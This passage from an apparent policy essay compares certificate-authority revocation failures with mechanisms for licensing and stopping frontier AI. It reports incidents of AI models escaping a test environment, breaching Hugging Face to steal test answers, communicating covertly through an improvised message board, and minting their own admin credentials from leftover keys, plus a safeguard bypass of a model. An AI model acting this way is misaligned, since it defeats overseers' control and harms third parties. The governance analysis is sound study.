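Microsoft's case began with a copy-and-paste error. Its certificates with RSA keys, a common type, contain a setting called keyEncipherment, which some older kinds of secure connection need. A policy document wrongly stated that the setting was absent. The certificates themselves were exactly as Microsoft had always intended them to be, but each one contradicted the policy, which put it on the five-day list. Microsoft PKI Services, the part of the company that runs its CA, reported these events:

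- July 21, 2024: Microsoft publishes the document with the error.
- April 21, 2025: A new version replaces it. In the nine months between, Microsoft has issued 100,322,979 certificates that contradict the old one.
- April 25: An outside researcher reports mismatches between the certificates and the policy.
- May 9: Microsoft acknowledges that it has missed the deadline. Of the certificates, 75,361,465 are still valid.
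- May 28: It begins revoking in weekly batches, which it plans to continue until November 15.
- Late August: It has revoked 7,606,812. Another 36,896,025 have expired without revocation since the batches began, and 26,644,634 remain.

Nearly five certificates had expired for each one Microsoft revoked. Microsoft intended most certificates to expire, and under the full schedule it would revoke about 15 million by mid-November and let about 56 million expire.

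Microsoft blamed the size of its CRLs. Only four intermediate CAs had issued all the certificates, and each had a single undivided list. Revoking everything at once would have put some 19 million entries on each list, and Microsoft projected sizes above 600 MB. It set itself a limit of 10 MB. Chrome's root program pointed out that other CAs published larger lists, including one of 99 MB, and said it knew of no problems with them. Microsoft answered that a list of about 5 MB had already caused failures on some Android devices with little memory. Nobody had a good measurement of how large a list could safely be, and it would have been better to get one before the incident.

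The batches did little for security because Microsoft, to keep the lists short, chose certificates that nobody was using and that would soon expire. An entry can come off the list after expiry. Lijun Liao, a participant, suggested revoking the active certificates instead. There were about 4.5 million of these at the start. At the 2015 average of 38 bytes per entry, they would have added roughly 43 MB to each of the four lists. That is far above Microsoft's limit but less than half the size of the list Chrome had found elsewhere.

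Microsoft could also have revoked the four intermediate CAs, which would have canceled all the certificates below them. Mozilla asked about this because four entries would have been much easier to send to Firefox. But Microsoft had no substitutes ready. About 4% of the traffic to its services came from old devices that didn't trust its root, so any new intermediate CA needed a signature from another company's CA, which required a contract. Chrome's root program calculated that preparing the substitutes would take about 145 days. Revoking the intermediates would also have canceled valid certificates from outside the nine-month period.

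The slow schedule didn't prevent mistakes either. In a batch on June 5, Microsoft PKI Services revoked about 25,000 certificates with the wrong reason code, which led to another incident report. The same CA was much faster with a small group. Microsoft PKI Services (2025) reports that when it found 784 faulty certificates in July 2025, it revoked 770 within about a day and a half, and the other 14 expired.

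Shorter lifetimes would have avoided most of the revocations. In June, Microsoft found that 75% of the certificates could have had 30-day lifetimes, because they belonged to things like test systems that it created and soon deleted. With those lifetimes, the last of them would have expired by May 21, a week before the first batch of revocations, leaving about 19 million certificates to revoke instead of 75 million.

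Yet by August, Microsoft expected to move only 25% of its certificates to 30-day lifetimes within the next 9 to 12 months, and said 75% was the technical maximum. The teams that used the certificates often didn't know how long a workload would run. They also depended on other systems and had rules about deploying changes safely. Software that renews its own certificates can use short lifetimes even when the length of a job is unknown, but a team that installs certificates by hand will want one that outlasts the job. AI developers would probably ask for long licenses for the same reason, since an agent's task or a training run with many restarts can take longer than planned.

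### What happened to Entrust

Root programs can't make a CA revoke a certificate, but they can stop trusting the CA. Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, lost Chrome's trust in 2024. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes persistent problems going back to 2020. One of the last was very similar to Microsoft's. Entrust had made a typographical error in a policy document, and Morton (2024), in *Entrust*, reported that it had failed to revoke the certificates that didn't match the document, of which there were only a little over 6,000.

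On June 27, 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. Keyfactor's *Google’s Distrust in Entrust* quotes Google's reasons, including a "pattern of compliance failures" and "unmet improvement commitments". Google was therefore punishing a record of broken promises, which is consistent with what Chrome's root program told DigiCert a month later about a single delay.

The sanction gave websites time to adjust. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the block was due to start on November 1, but Google moved it to November 12 to match a Chrome release. Certificates from before the cut-off kept working until they expired. Google noted that a site could postpone the change by installing a new Entrust certificate just before the deadline. Because certificates could then last 398 days, some sites could have stayed with Entrust until December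 2025.

A licensing authority could discipline a careless issuer the same way, by having chips or cloud providers reject its new licenses but honor its old ones until they expire. This works only when the existing licenses are sound. If someone stole the issuer's signing key, they could backdate new licenses to pass as old ones, so continuing to honor old licenses would be much riskier.

### When revoking does more harm than the fault

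One participant in the Microsoft discussion compared the revocations to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. There are many similar cases. In 2019, CAs had to replace certificates because a default setting in popular software gave their serial numbers 63 random bits instead of the required 64, which halved the number of possible serial numbers to about nine billion billion. The SSL Store's *Mass Revocation* called the result a major business disruption, though the company sells certificates and had to deal with the unhappy customers. In 2021, Let's Encrypt found that its certificates, 185 million by one participant's count, lasted one second longer than the 90 days it had promised. It decided not to revoke them because that wouldn't make the web any safer. HARICA (2026), a Greek CA, reported that it had issued certificates that permitted a use its policy document excluded.

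The objection is a good one, because revocation in cases like these burdens website operators and visitors who had no part in the error, and it may improve security very little or not at all. Frequent revocation for trivial reasons can also teach people to ignore warnings that matter.

But a CA that has made a mistake is badly placed to judge whether the mistake was harmless, because it wants to keep its customers and may not know what an attacker could do. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reproduces a statement in which Entrust's chief executive told customers, after Google's announcement, that there had been "no security implications". DigiCert's missing underscore weakened the check on who controlled a domain, even though it looked like a punctuation error.

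Strict deadlines also reveal who can't meet them, though a planned test could do the same without breaking anything. A DigiCert customer who needed five days to replace a certificate over an underscore would have needed just as long if a thief had taken the key. Discovering this over a harmless fault does less damage than discovering it after a theft, but the option of testing weakens this argument for strict deadlines. Mozilla now requires CAs to prepare and test plans for mass revocation.

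The argument for proportionate deadlines therefore supports giving CAs more time for certain faults, provided that someone other than the CA names those faults beforehand. It doesn't support letting each CA decide during its own emergency, which is roughly what happens now. In the DigiCert discussion, Ryan of Chrome's root program suggested a way to avoid some revocations altogether. A CA could use three separate methods to check that an applicant controls a domain before issuing a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the other two would still support the certificate, and the CA might not need to revoke it.

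### Preparing a compute authority for the same pressure

No government yet runs a licensing system for frontier training, so governments could still write these distinctions into the rules before the first incident. The most useful distinction is between emergencies and paperwork faults. A simple test would be whether the authority would have granted the license if it had known the correct facts. Suppose a license for a cluster of 100,000 chips gives the wrong street address. If the real building would also have qualified, the authority can correct the address at the next renewal while the cluster keeps running. Halting the cluster for a day would cost about $5.8 million under the assumptions used earlier. If the developer gave a false address to hide the cluster from inspectors, the license fails the test.

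The same test would have sorted Let's Encrypt's certificates quite well, since the 445 were the ones it clearly should not have issued. Expiring licenses make the sorting easier, because with a seven-day license renewed daily, most errors would be gone within a week even without revocation. A theft of the authority's signing key or an unapproved training run would still need the fastest stop available.

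The authority should also settle exceptions in advance. DigiCert had to judge thousands of claims in days, with no list of critical customers and no agreed standard. When a compute authority with a handful of license holders grants a license, it could ask the holder which services people's safety depends on and how long each service would need to switch to an alternative. A hospital's diagnostic system might get 48 hours on an approved model, and a training run might get only enough time to save a checkpoint. Every exception would need an end date, and the authority should refuse new claims during an incident unless the facts have changed. Developers would try to describe all their work as critical, but the authority would have months to check.

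Microsoft's experience shows why authorizations should come in groups that an authority can revoke separately. How the issuer forms the groups matters as much as how many there are. Microsoft's new system randomly assigns each certificate to one of many lists. This keeps every list short, but another error like the one in 2025 would add entries to all of them. At 38 bytes each, 75 million entries would take up about 2.9 GB, so Microsoft would need nearly 300 lists to keep each below 10 MB. If it grouped certificates by policy version or week of issue instead, it could revoke the faulty ones together and leave the others valid.

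For AI, it would probably be useful to issue separate licenses for each training run, each data center and, if the chips can distinguish types of work, each type of work. These would make an authority's threat to stop a training run more credible, because an authority that could only stop everything a company does would hesitate for the same reasons DigiCert did.

Replacements need to be ready before a certificate or license is revoked. Microsoft responded to its 145-day problem by planning spare intermediate CAs, including six under its new root to back up the six that would issue certificates. A compute authority would need at least one spare signing key that every chip already accepted. Before canceling a faulty license, it should also deliver a corrected one and confirm that the chips have loaded it. A developer that loses a license for misconduct should not get a replacement license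 for the training run, but its customers may still need another model or provider.

### Many small holders or a few large ones

It matters to a compute authority whether large customers make delay more likely, because frontier AI has only a handful of developers. The web's cases are too few and too different to give a firm answer. The fourth case is SHECA's delay in 2025. SHECA had to revoke 6,920 certificates after an error, and two partner companies, Xinnet and China Mobile Cloud, handled all of them.

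| Case | Holders | Revoked by the deadline | Delay beyond the deadline | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | Very many, mostly small | 56% | 85 days for the last certificates | Websites that had not replaced their certificates |
| DigiCert, 2024 | About 6,800 | None | Four days | Manual replacement, critical services and a court order |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Microsoft's own services | None | More than six months, as planned | Undivided CRLs and no substitute issuers |
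| SHECA, 2025 | Customers of two large partners | Most | Eight days, as planned | One partner's freeze on changes |

SHECA's figures come closest to isolating one large company's effect on revocation delays. After the deadline, 1,391 certificates still had to be revoked, and 1,354 of them (97%) belonged to China Mobile Cloud, which had a fifth of all the faulty certificates. The company had stopped all changes to its systems to keep them stable during a major event, so it couldn't install the software that would have replaced the certificates. Preparation mattered more than size, since Xinnet had four times as many faulty certificates but had almost finished replacing them because it had automated the work.

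Microsoft was the slowest to revoke, although it should have had the easiest case. It issued the certificates, held the keys and could renew more than 99% of them centrally. It had no outside customers to contact or face legal action from. Because Microsoft was both issuer and holder, nobody involved gained from insisting on speed. An AI company that issued licenses for its own data centers would be in the same position.

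Small certificate holders mostly delay revocation because they miss the email or lack the staff to respond, and automation can fix much of that. Large holders are easy to reach and can usually act quickly, but they can also refuse, because they have lawyers, contacts at the issuer and services that the public depends on. Each of them can also delay a large share of all revocations. An authority over frontier AI would deal almost entirely with large holders. We should expect it to do well when a developer wants the problem fixed, such as after a theft of credentials, and badly when the developer disputes the decision.

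One customer's court order covered that customer's certificates, but DigiCert had no way to separate deserving cases from the rest, so it postponed all the revocations. This suggests that an AI authority could limit the damage by treating each license separately in its rules, so that a court order protecting one developer's training run wouldn't delay action against the others. The authority could also avoid relying on license fees from the companies it regulates, since an issuer that depends on a few customers' payments has a financial reason to delay revocation.

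## Deciding who may order a stop and how it can be contested

On the web, several organizations share control over revocation. Outside researchers often find the fault, the CA revokes the certificate, browsers reject it, and root programs can punish a CA that delays. There is no standard appeal, so a customer who objects has to go to court, as one DigiCert customer did in 2024. An authority with the power to stop AI systems would need clearer rules on who establishes the facts, who gives the order, who carries it out, who hears an appeal, and whether the system stays off during the appeal. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, proposes a rule for each.

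### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that American companies had no duty to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to impose that duty within 90 days of enactment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

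A system has to meet two tests. The computing power used to develop it must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach $100 million in about 21 days. The operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would update these definitions every year.

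The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. These are all controls on deployed systems. A laboratory could train a model of any size, and the bill would not cover that model until the laboratory sold access to it.

The revenue test might also exempt new models for months after their release. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if officials applied the test to each model separately, the model would not be covered until at least January 2027. They could avoid this by treating all of a company's related models as one technology.

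### Who establishes the facts

Homeland Security could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behavior kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
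- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second trigger comes very late, and the fourth is so broad that a shopping agent buying the wrong product might meet it. The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, whereas a CA has 24 hours to revoke a certificate after the most serious faults. The department could issue subpoenas and investigate, but it would often first hear of an incident from the company it might have to stop.

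The sponsors presented the bill as a response to a breach that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

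OpenAI had a chance to stop the test much earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The employees on call decided the test could continue. A month before, another team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission.

The bill might not have covered this incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while the breach began inside a test. The model mainly responsible was also a research prototype that OpenAI had never offered to customers. A lawyer could reply that the test was no longer structured once the agents were inside another company's servers, but the bill's text is unclear on this. The drafting date on the sponsors' copy is July 13, eight days before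 OpenAI's announcement, so the drafters probably had other dangers in mind. Congress could cover such cases by counting any unauthorized effect outside the test environment as an incident, whether or not the model was for sale.

It would also help if someone with less at stake judged the evidence. On June 27, employees of OpenAI, the company running the test, made that judgment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes placing outside evaluators inside laboratories with access similar to employees'. Such an evaluator might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's staff, but could have reported the alert to an authority that day.

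### Who gives the order and who carries it out

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them would have a veto. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill sets out a range of measures that the department should consider requiring companies to prepare:

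1. Slow the system down, or limit its users or computing power.
2. Disable one of its capabilities.
3. Suspend it.
4. Shut it down.

Companies might also have to prepare to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This resembles the baseline of permitted uses that Petrie and colleagues suggest for chips. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't repeat this duty in the part on emergency orders, where the only comparable protection is a proportionality requirement.

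The company would carry out the order itself. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and tell the department that it had complied. The department would then verify this. According to Semafor, a shutdown might not always be easy, because models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The maximum would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a system that barely met the revenue test, which would earn about $1.4 million a day. But a system earning more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the maximum penalty. The department would also have to give notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a penalty, which takes time. The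 bill's other remedy, a lawsuit by the attorney general asking a federal court to enforce the order, would be the more effective threat against the largest companies.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government had already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw an AI service in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

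The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1.

Anthropic complied while arguing that the order was a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the software flaws that Fable found in Amazon's report, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an incentive to make the problem look minor, but it also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter refused harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The stop produced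 some changes, although the government could perhaps have got them without cutting off every customer.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Fable order as a second reason for the bill, on the grounds that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But a weakness in a model's safeguards isn't one of the four kinds of incident in the bill, so Homeland Security probably couldn't have used it to order this stop unless the weakness had already led to something worse.

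A provider can also cut off a customer in one country because of a law made elsewhere. In July 2025, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, the American company Microsoft responded by suspending Nayara's email and other essential cloud services. India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara had to go to the Delhi High Court to contest the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month.

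Governments sometimes make a request instead of issuing an order that a company could challenge in court. DW reported that, around the time of the Fable dispute, OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company may comply with such a request to stay on good terms with officials, and its customers may never learn why access was limited.

### Whether the system stays off during an appeal

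Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The order would stay in force while the Secretary decided. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The first appeal therefore goes to the official who gave the order, and that official can reject it by doing nothing. The short deadline still has some value, because the company quickly learns the outcome and can concentrate on the court. Had the same timetable applied to Fable 5, Anthropic would have had an answer by June 19, 12 days before service returned.

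For a training run, whether the stop stays in force during an appeal may matter more than who wins. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, an idle cluster costs $4.8 million a day. If the developer used the full 48 hours and the authority took the full five days, a wrongful stop would cost $33.6 million by the time of the first answer, or about 8% of the cost of the run. If the run could continue during the appeal, however, a developer could lose after two months in court and still keep a nearly finished model.

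This favors keeping the training run stopped during the appeal but deciding the appeal quickly. If the developer wins, it can resume from a checkpoint. If the run continued and the developer lost, the authority couldn't undo what the developer had gained from the training. The balance is different for a deployed model that a hospital relies on, because a wrongful stop could permanently harm patients. It may be better to move the hospital to an older model during the appeal.

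Expiring chip licenses would make it harder for a court to suspend a stop order. To suspend an order against a cloud provider, a judge only has to tell the authority not to enforce it. But a chip whose license has expired stays off until someone signs a new one, so the judge would have to order the authority to issue licenses, and an authority that disliked the ruling could delay. The law could prevent this by requiring the authority to deposit a few days' worth of signed licenses with the court in advance, though the court would then have to guard them against theft.

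### Europe's powers and Amodei's proposal

The European Union's AI Act already covers some of the same models. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and open a dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. It can then require the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

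The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but a challenged decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act | Export order on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Law, with these powers available since August 2026 | In force from June 12 to June 30, 2026 |
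| Who establishes the facts | Homeland Security, largely from company reports | The Commission, with independent scientists | The US government, after a report by Amazon's researchers |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Commission | Commerce Department |
| Who carries it out | The system's operator | The model's provider | Anthropic |
| How the company can contest it | Petition to the Secretary, and a federal appeals court | EU courts | Anthropic negotiated with the government |
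| Does the stop hold meanwhile? | Yes, while the Secretary considers a petition | Yes, unless a court suspends it | Yes |

The EU's powers also apply to models on the market. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so officials may find out about a large run before it ends. But withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop anyone from training it, especially in another country.

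*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on November 30, outlines legislation that would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would also limit how soon a much stronger model could help develop its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days.

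Blocking a run before it starts avoids many of the problems of stopping one halfway. The developer has no partly trained model to hide and can use the chips for something else. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an authority would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behavior of earlier models. Concerns about these can justify waiting. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. An outside inspector could assess at least the security before a run began.

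Anthropic made that decision about its own model and could have decided otherwise. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The objection is weaker against a law that binds every company, but it is a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the thresholds or the inspectors.

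### The case against a central off-switch

The most obvious danger is that a government will use its power against companies it dislikes. Months before the Fable order in June, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people in the industry saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The letter's lack of detail made it hard for outsiders to judge.

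Someone who stole the authority's key for signing stop orders could also shut down every system that obeyed them, and someone with a stolen license key could keep a forbidden run going. The thief might be an AI system. During the OpenAI incident, according to Axios, one of the company's internal models found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself new administrator credentials.

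Foreign buyers have a further reason to worry, because they can't vote for the government that controls the switch. The Fable order applied to the citizens of every other country, including close allies. Chinese officials had raised a similar concern about hardware in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Days later, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post arguing that chips should have neither kill switches nor secret backdoors. He wrote that a built-in control beyond the owner's reach would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit, and that customers should choose whether to use monitoring software. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it would lose sales if foreign buyers distrusted its chips, but that interest also makes it a credible source on how buyers might react.

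These objections apply most strongly to off switches inside chips, because a chip that needs a license gives an outsider control over a machine its owner could otherwise run alone. A cloud provider can already cut off its customers, so a legal procedure for doing this adds less danger and may even protect customers by limiting when it can happen.

### Several signatures and orders that expire

Requiring several people to sign a stop order is one way to guard against both abuse and theft. Suppose five independent officials each hold a key and an order needs any three of them. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any particular key, the chance of stealing at least three is about one in 100,000. The officials could still usually issue an order in an emergency. If each has a 5% chance of being unreachable, the order fails about once in 860 attempts. With one official it would fail one time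 in 20, and if all five had to sign, it would fail more than one time in five.

The calculation assumes that the officials, their computers and their motives are independent. Five officials whom the same president can dismiss provide little protection against that president. A better group might include a judge, a technical agency and a body that the legislature appoints.

With expiring licenses, a chip needs signatures to continue rather than to stop. If *n* officials hold keys and a renewal needs *k* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 officials can stop the chip by refusing to sign. When any three of five can renew, stopping a run takes three refusals. Raising the requirement to four makes a license harder to forge, but then any two officials can stop a run, as can an accident that puts two of them out of reach.

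The number of signatures required for renewal also affects foreign buyers. A country might accept licensed chips if its own government held one of the keys. If one signature were enough, that government could keep the chips running even if every other signer wanted to stop them. If every signature were required, its key would give it no protection, since any other signer could stop the chips. An intermediate requirement would let several friendly governments protect a buyer together, but only if they agreed.

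Requiring several signatures doesn't help when all the signers share a bad reason for stopping a company. Published rules and narrow triggers make such a reason easier to detect. An order could name the trigger, summarize the evidence and state what the company must do to get the system back, with secret details going only to the company and the court. The bill would require a report to Congress on each order, including the determination behind it, but it sets no deadline for the report and no end date for the order.

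An order could instead expire automatically. If the Fable order had lasted seven days at a time, the government would have had to renew it on June 19 and June 26, and could have been required to show a judge new evidence each time. But a dangerous system could come back on because officials missed a deadline or the court was closed, just as a soft-fail browser accepts a revoked certificate when its status check goes unanswered. Automatic expiry therefore suits precautionary orders based on uncertain evidence. After an authority has shown that a system escaped control, it would be safer to keep the system off until the operator has fixed the cause.

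### Wrongful stops and refusals to stop

Customers notice a wrongful stop within minutes, and the company has lawyers, a public platform and often a strong technical case to contest it with. Anthropic published its objections on the evening of the Fable order and had its model back in 19 days. The stop harmed customers, but most of the harm ended when the service returned.

When someone wrongly refuses to stop a system, the mistake may not be visible until the harm occurs. Hugging Face didn't know on June 27 that OpenAI's employees were deciding whether to halt a test, so it couldn't object. On July 19, more than three weeks later, agents exploited another flaw and then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Interrupting the test in June would have lost OpenAI some research time, but the people who would have benefited most worked for another company.

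The bill's appeal rights reflect the same imbalance. Under the bill, only the company subject to an order can petition the Secretary or ask the appeals court for review. Its customers can't, and neither can anyone who believes the department should have ordered a stop and didn't. Injured outsiders can still sue, and Amodei wants to preserve this. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and may be little use if the harm is very large.

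A fairer procedure would also allow challenges to a refusal to order a stop. If an evaluator inside a laboratory recommended a stop, the authority could have 24 hours to order one or explain in writing why it hadn't, and the evaluator could appeal to a second official. This would produce some unnecessary stops, especially at first. Pausing an internal test like OpenAI's for a day would usually do little harm, because no customer depends on it. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the evaluator should need stronger evidence, and the authority should normally start by restricting the dangerous capability.

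## Rehearsing a revocation and checking that it took effect

A stop order relies on software, contact lists and working habits that nobody needs in an ordinary week. Customers complain within minutes if the system that grants authorizations breaks, but a fault in the system that revokes them can stay hidden until somebody urgently needs to stop something, because websites, training runs and agents keep running. CAs now have to rehearse mass revocations, and outsiders can check some of what they report. AI has no equivalent yet, but cloud companies and owners of agent gateways could start rehearsing today.

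### Test sites that browsers should reject

The CA/Browser Forum's rules require every CA to run at least three public test sites for each of its root certificates: one with a valid certificate, one with an expired certificate and one with a revoked certificate. If a browser opens the third site without a warning, it has missed the revocation.

The revoked certificate used in the test must not have expired. In *BR clarification re* (Markham, 2017), Mozilla interprets "revoked" in the rule to mean unexpired and listed as revoked. A browser would reject an expired certificate because of its date, so the test would appear to succeed even if the browser never checked for revocation.

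CAs often make mistakes when maintaining a test site for a revoked certificate. They have to replace the certificate before it expires and then revoke the replacement, whereas an expired certificate can stay on its test site forever. Let's Encrypt (2026) wrote a special program to replace and revoke these certificates and remarked that the task "gets messed up more than you might expect".

On December 29, 2025, Microsoft PKI Services learned from a public mailing list that its valid and revoked test certificates for two roots had all expired. It installed new ones that evening but didn't revoke the new "revoked" certificates until about noon the next day. For some 18 hours, a browser would have been correct to accept the sites using them, because they had not yet been revoked. Microsoft PKI Services also reported the problem about five days after the 72-hour deadline. Outsiders also found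 expired test certificates at ANF AC (2025) and at SHECA in March 2026, as wangjiatai reported.

Alarms also failed at Microsec, a Hungarian CA that automated the renewal of its valid test certificates in 2024 and then forgot to renew the revoked ones by hand. According to *Microsec* (szoke.sandor, 2024), one had been out of date for more than six months when Google noticed. Microsec's monitoring system normally warned staff about revoked or expiring certificates, but administrators had turned the warning off because these certificates were supposed to be revoked.

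At the CA Certainly, the fix for one failure hid a later one. In May 2025, Certainly stopped putting the address of its OCSP service in new certificates. *Certainly* (djeffery, 2025) describes how a script that still required the address crashed, and the test sites were down for 49 hours. Certainly then changed the system to use saved certificates whenever it couldn't get new ones. In 2026, an incompatible software update blocked renewal, and the sites served expired certificates for 23 days. *Certainly* (djeffery, 2026) explains that someone had set the monitor for the valid sites to ignore certificate errors, which made sense only for the other sites. Without the saved certificates, the sites would have gone down and set off an alarm.

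None of these lapses stopped a CA from revoking its customers' certificates, but they suggest an easy precaution for AI agents. A company could keep a revoked, unexpired test credential for every gateway, try it every few minutes, and raise an alarm if a gateway accepts it. The company should also check the reason for each refusal, because rejecting the credential as expired doesn't show that the gateway has received the revocation.

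### Mass-revocation plans and the argument over live tests

Test sites show whether a browser can detect one revocation, but not whether a CA can revoke a million certificates within days. Mozilla's root program first required CAs to plan for mass revocation, under a policy described in Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices*. In July 2025 the CA/Browser Forum added a similar rule as section 5.7.1.2 of its Baseline Requirements. According to the Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), 29 CAs voted for the rule, none voted against it and Entrust abstained. Since December 1, 2025, CAs have had to state publicly that they maintain a plan, test it every year and learn from the results.

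*Mass Revocation Plans*, a copy of the section, lists what each plan must contain:

1. measurable criteria for activating it
2. a way to keep customers' contact details current
3. a list of automated and manual steps
4. target times for assessing the incident, revoking and replacing certificates, and reviewing the response
5. methods for notifying customers
6. named roles
7. staff training
8. an annual test
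9. a schedule for updating the plan with lessons from tests and real incidents

One sample trigger in Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* is a fault that affects 100 certificates or 1% of a CA's active certificates. The 100-certificate threshold would suit only a small CA, since Let's Encrypt can issue more than that in a second.

The annual test can be a tabletop discussion, a simulation or an exercise on separate systems, but it must not revoke certificates that customers are using. Mozilla originally wanted CAs to revoke such certificates, and Wilson (2024), in *MRSP 3.0*, proposed that each CA revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates a year within five days. One CA's lawyers answered that the CA would have to change customer contracts first or risk lawsuits. Jeremy Rowley objected to breaking working websites just in case something was wrong, and preferred that Mozilla threaten to distrust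 CAs that revoke late.

Supporters replied that a controlled test would find the customers who can't cope before an attacker does. One supporter, Mike Shaver, wanted outsiders to draw the sample from public logs using a published random number, because a CA that drew a large or stubborn customer would be tempted to "roll the dice again". The sample was also so small that most customers could safely ignore the test. At a CA with ten million certificates, each certificate's yearly chance of selection would be three in a million.

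Even so, a random sample of 30 certificates might have been enough to expose SHECA's problem. SHECA published its plan on August 9, 2025, and held drills that month, but not with every partner. On October 9, during a real mass revocation, it discovered that China Mobile Cloud hadn't scheduled work on the replacement software the plan required, as wangjiatai reported. If China Mobile Cloud held a fifth of all SHECA's certificates, as it did of the faulty ones, a sample of 30 would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of its certificates.

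The public still learns little from the tests CAs do hold. Mozilla requires an independent assessment, but the plan can stay private and the published audit statement doesn't have to describe it. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, CAs must also obtain a report on the auditor's tests, the results and any deficiencies. Mozilla says in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) that it generally expects to read these reports only when it needs to, for example after an incident.

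### Checking a CA's account against public logs

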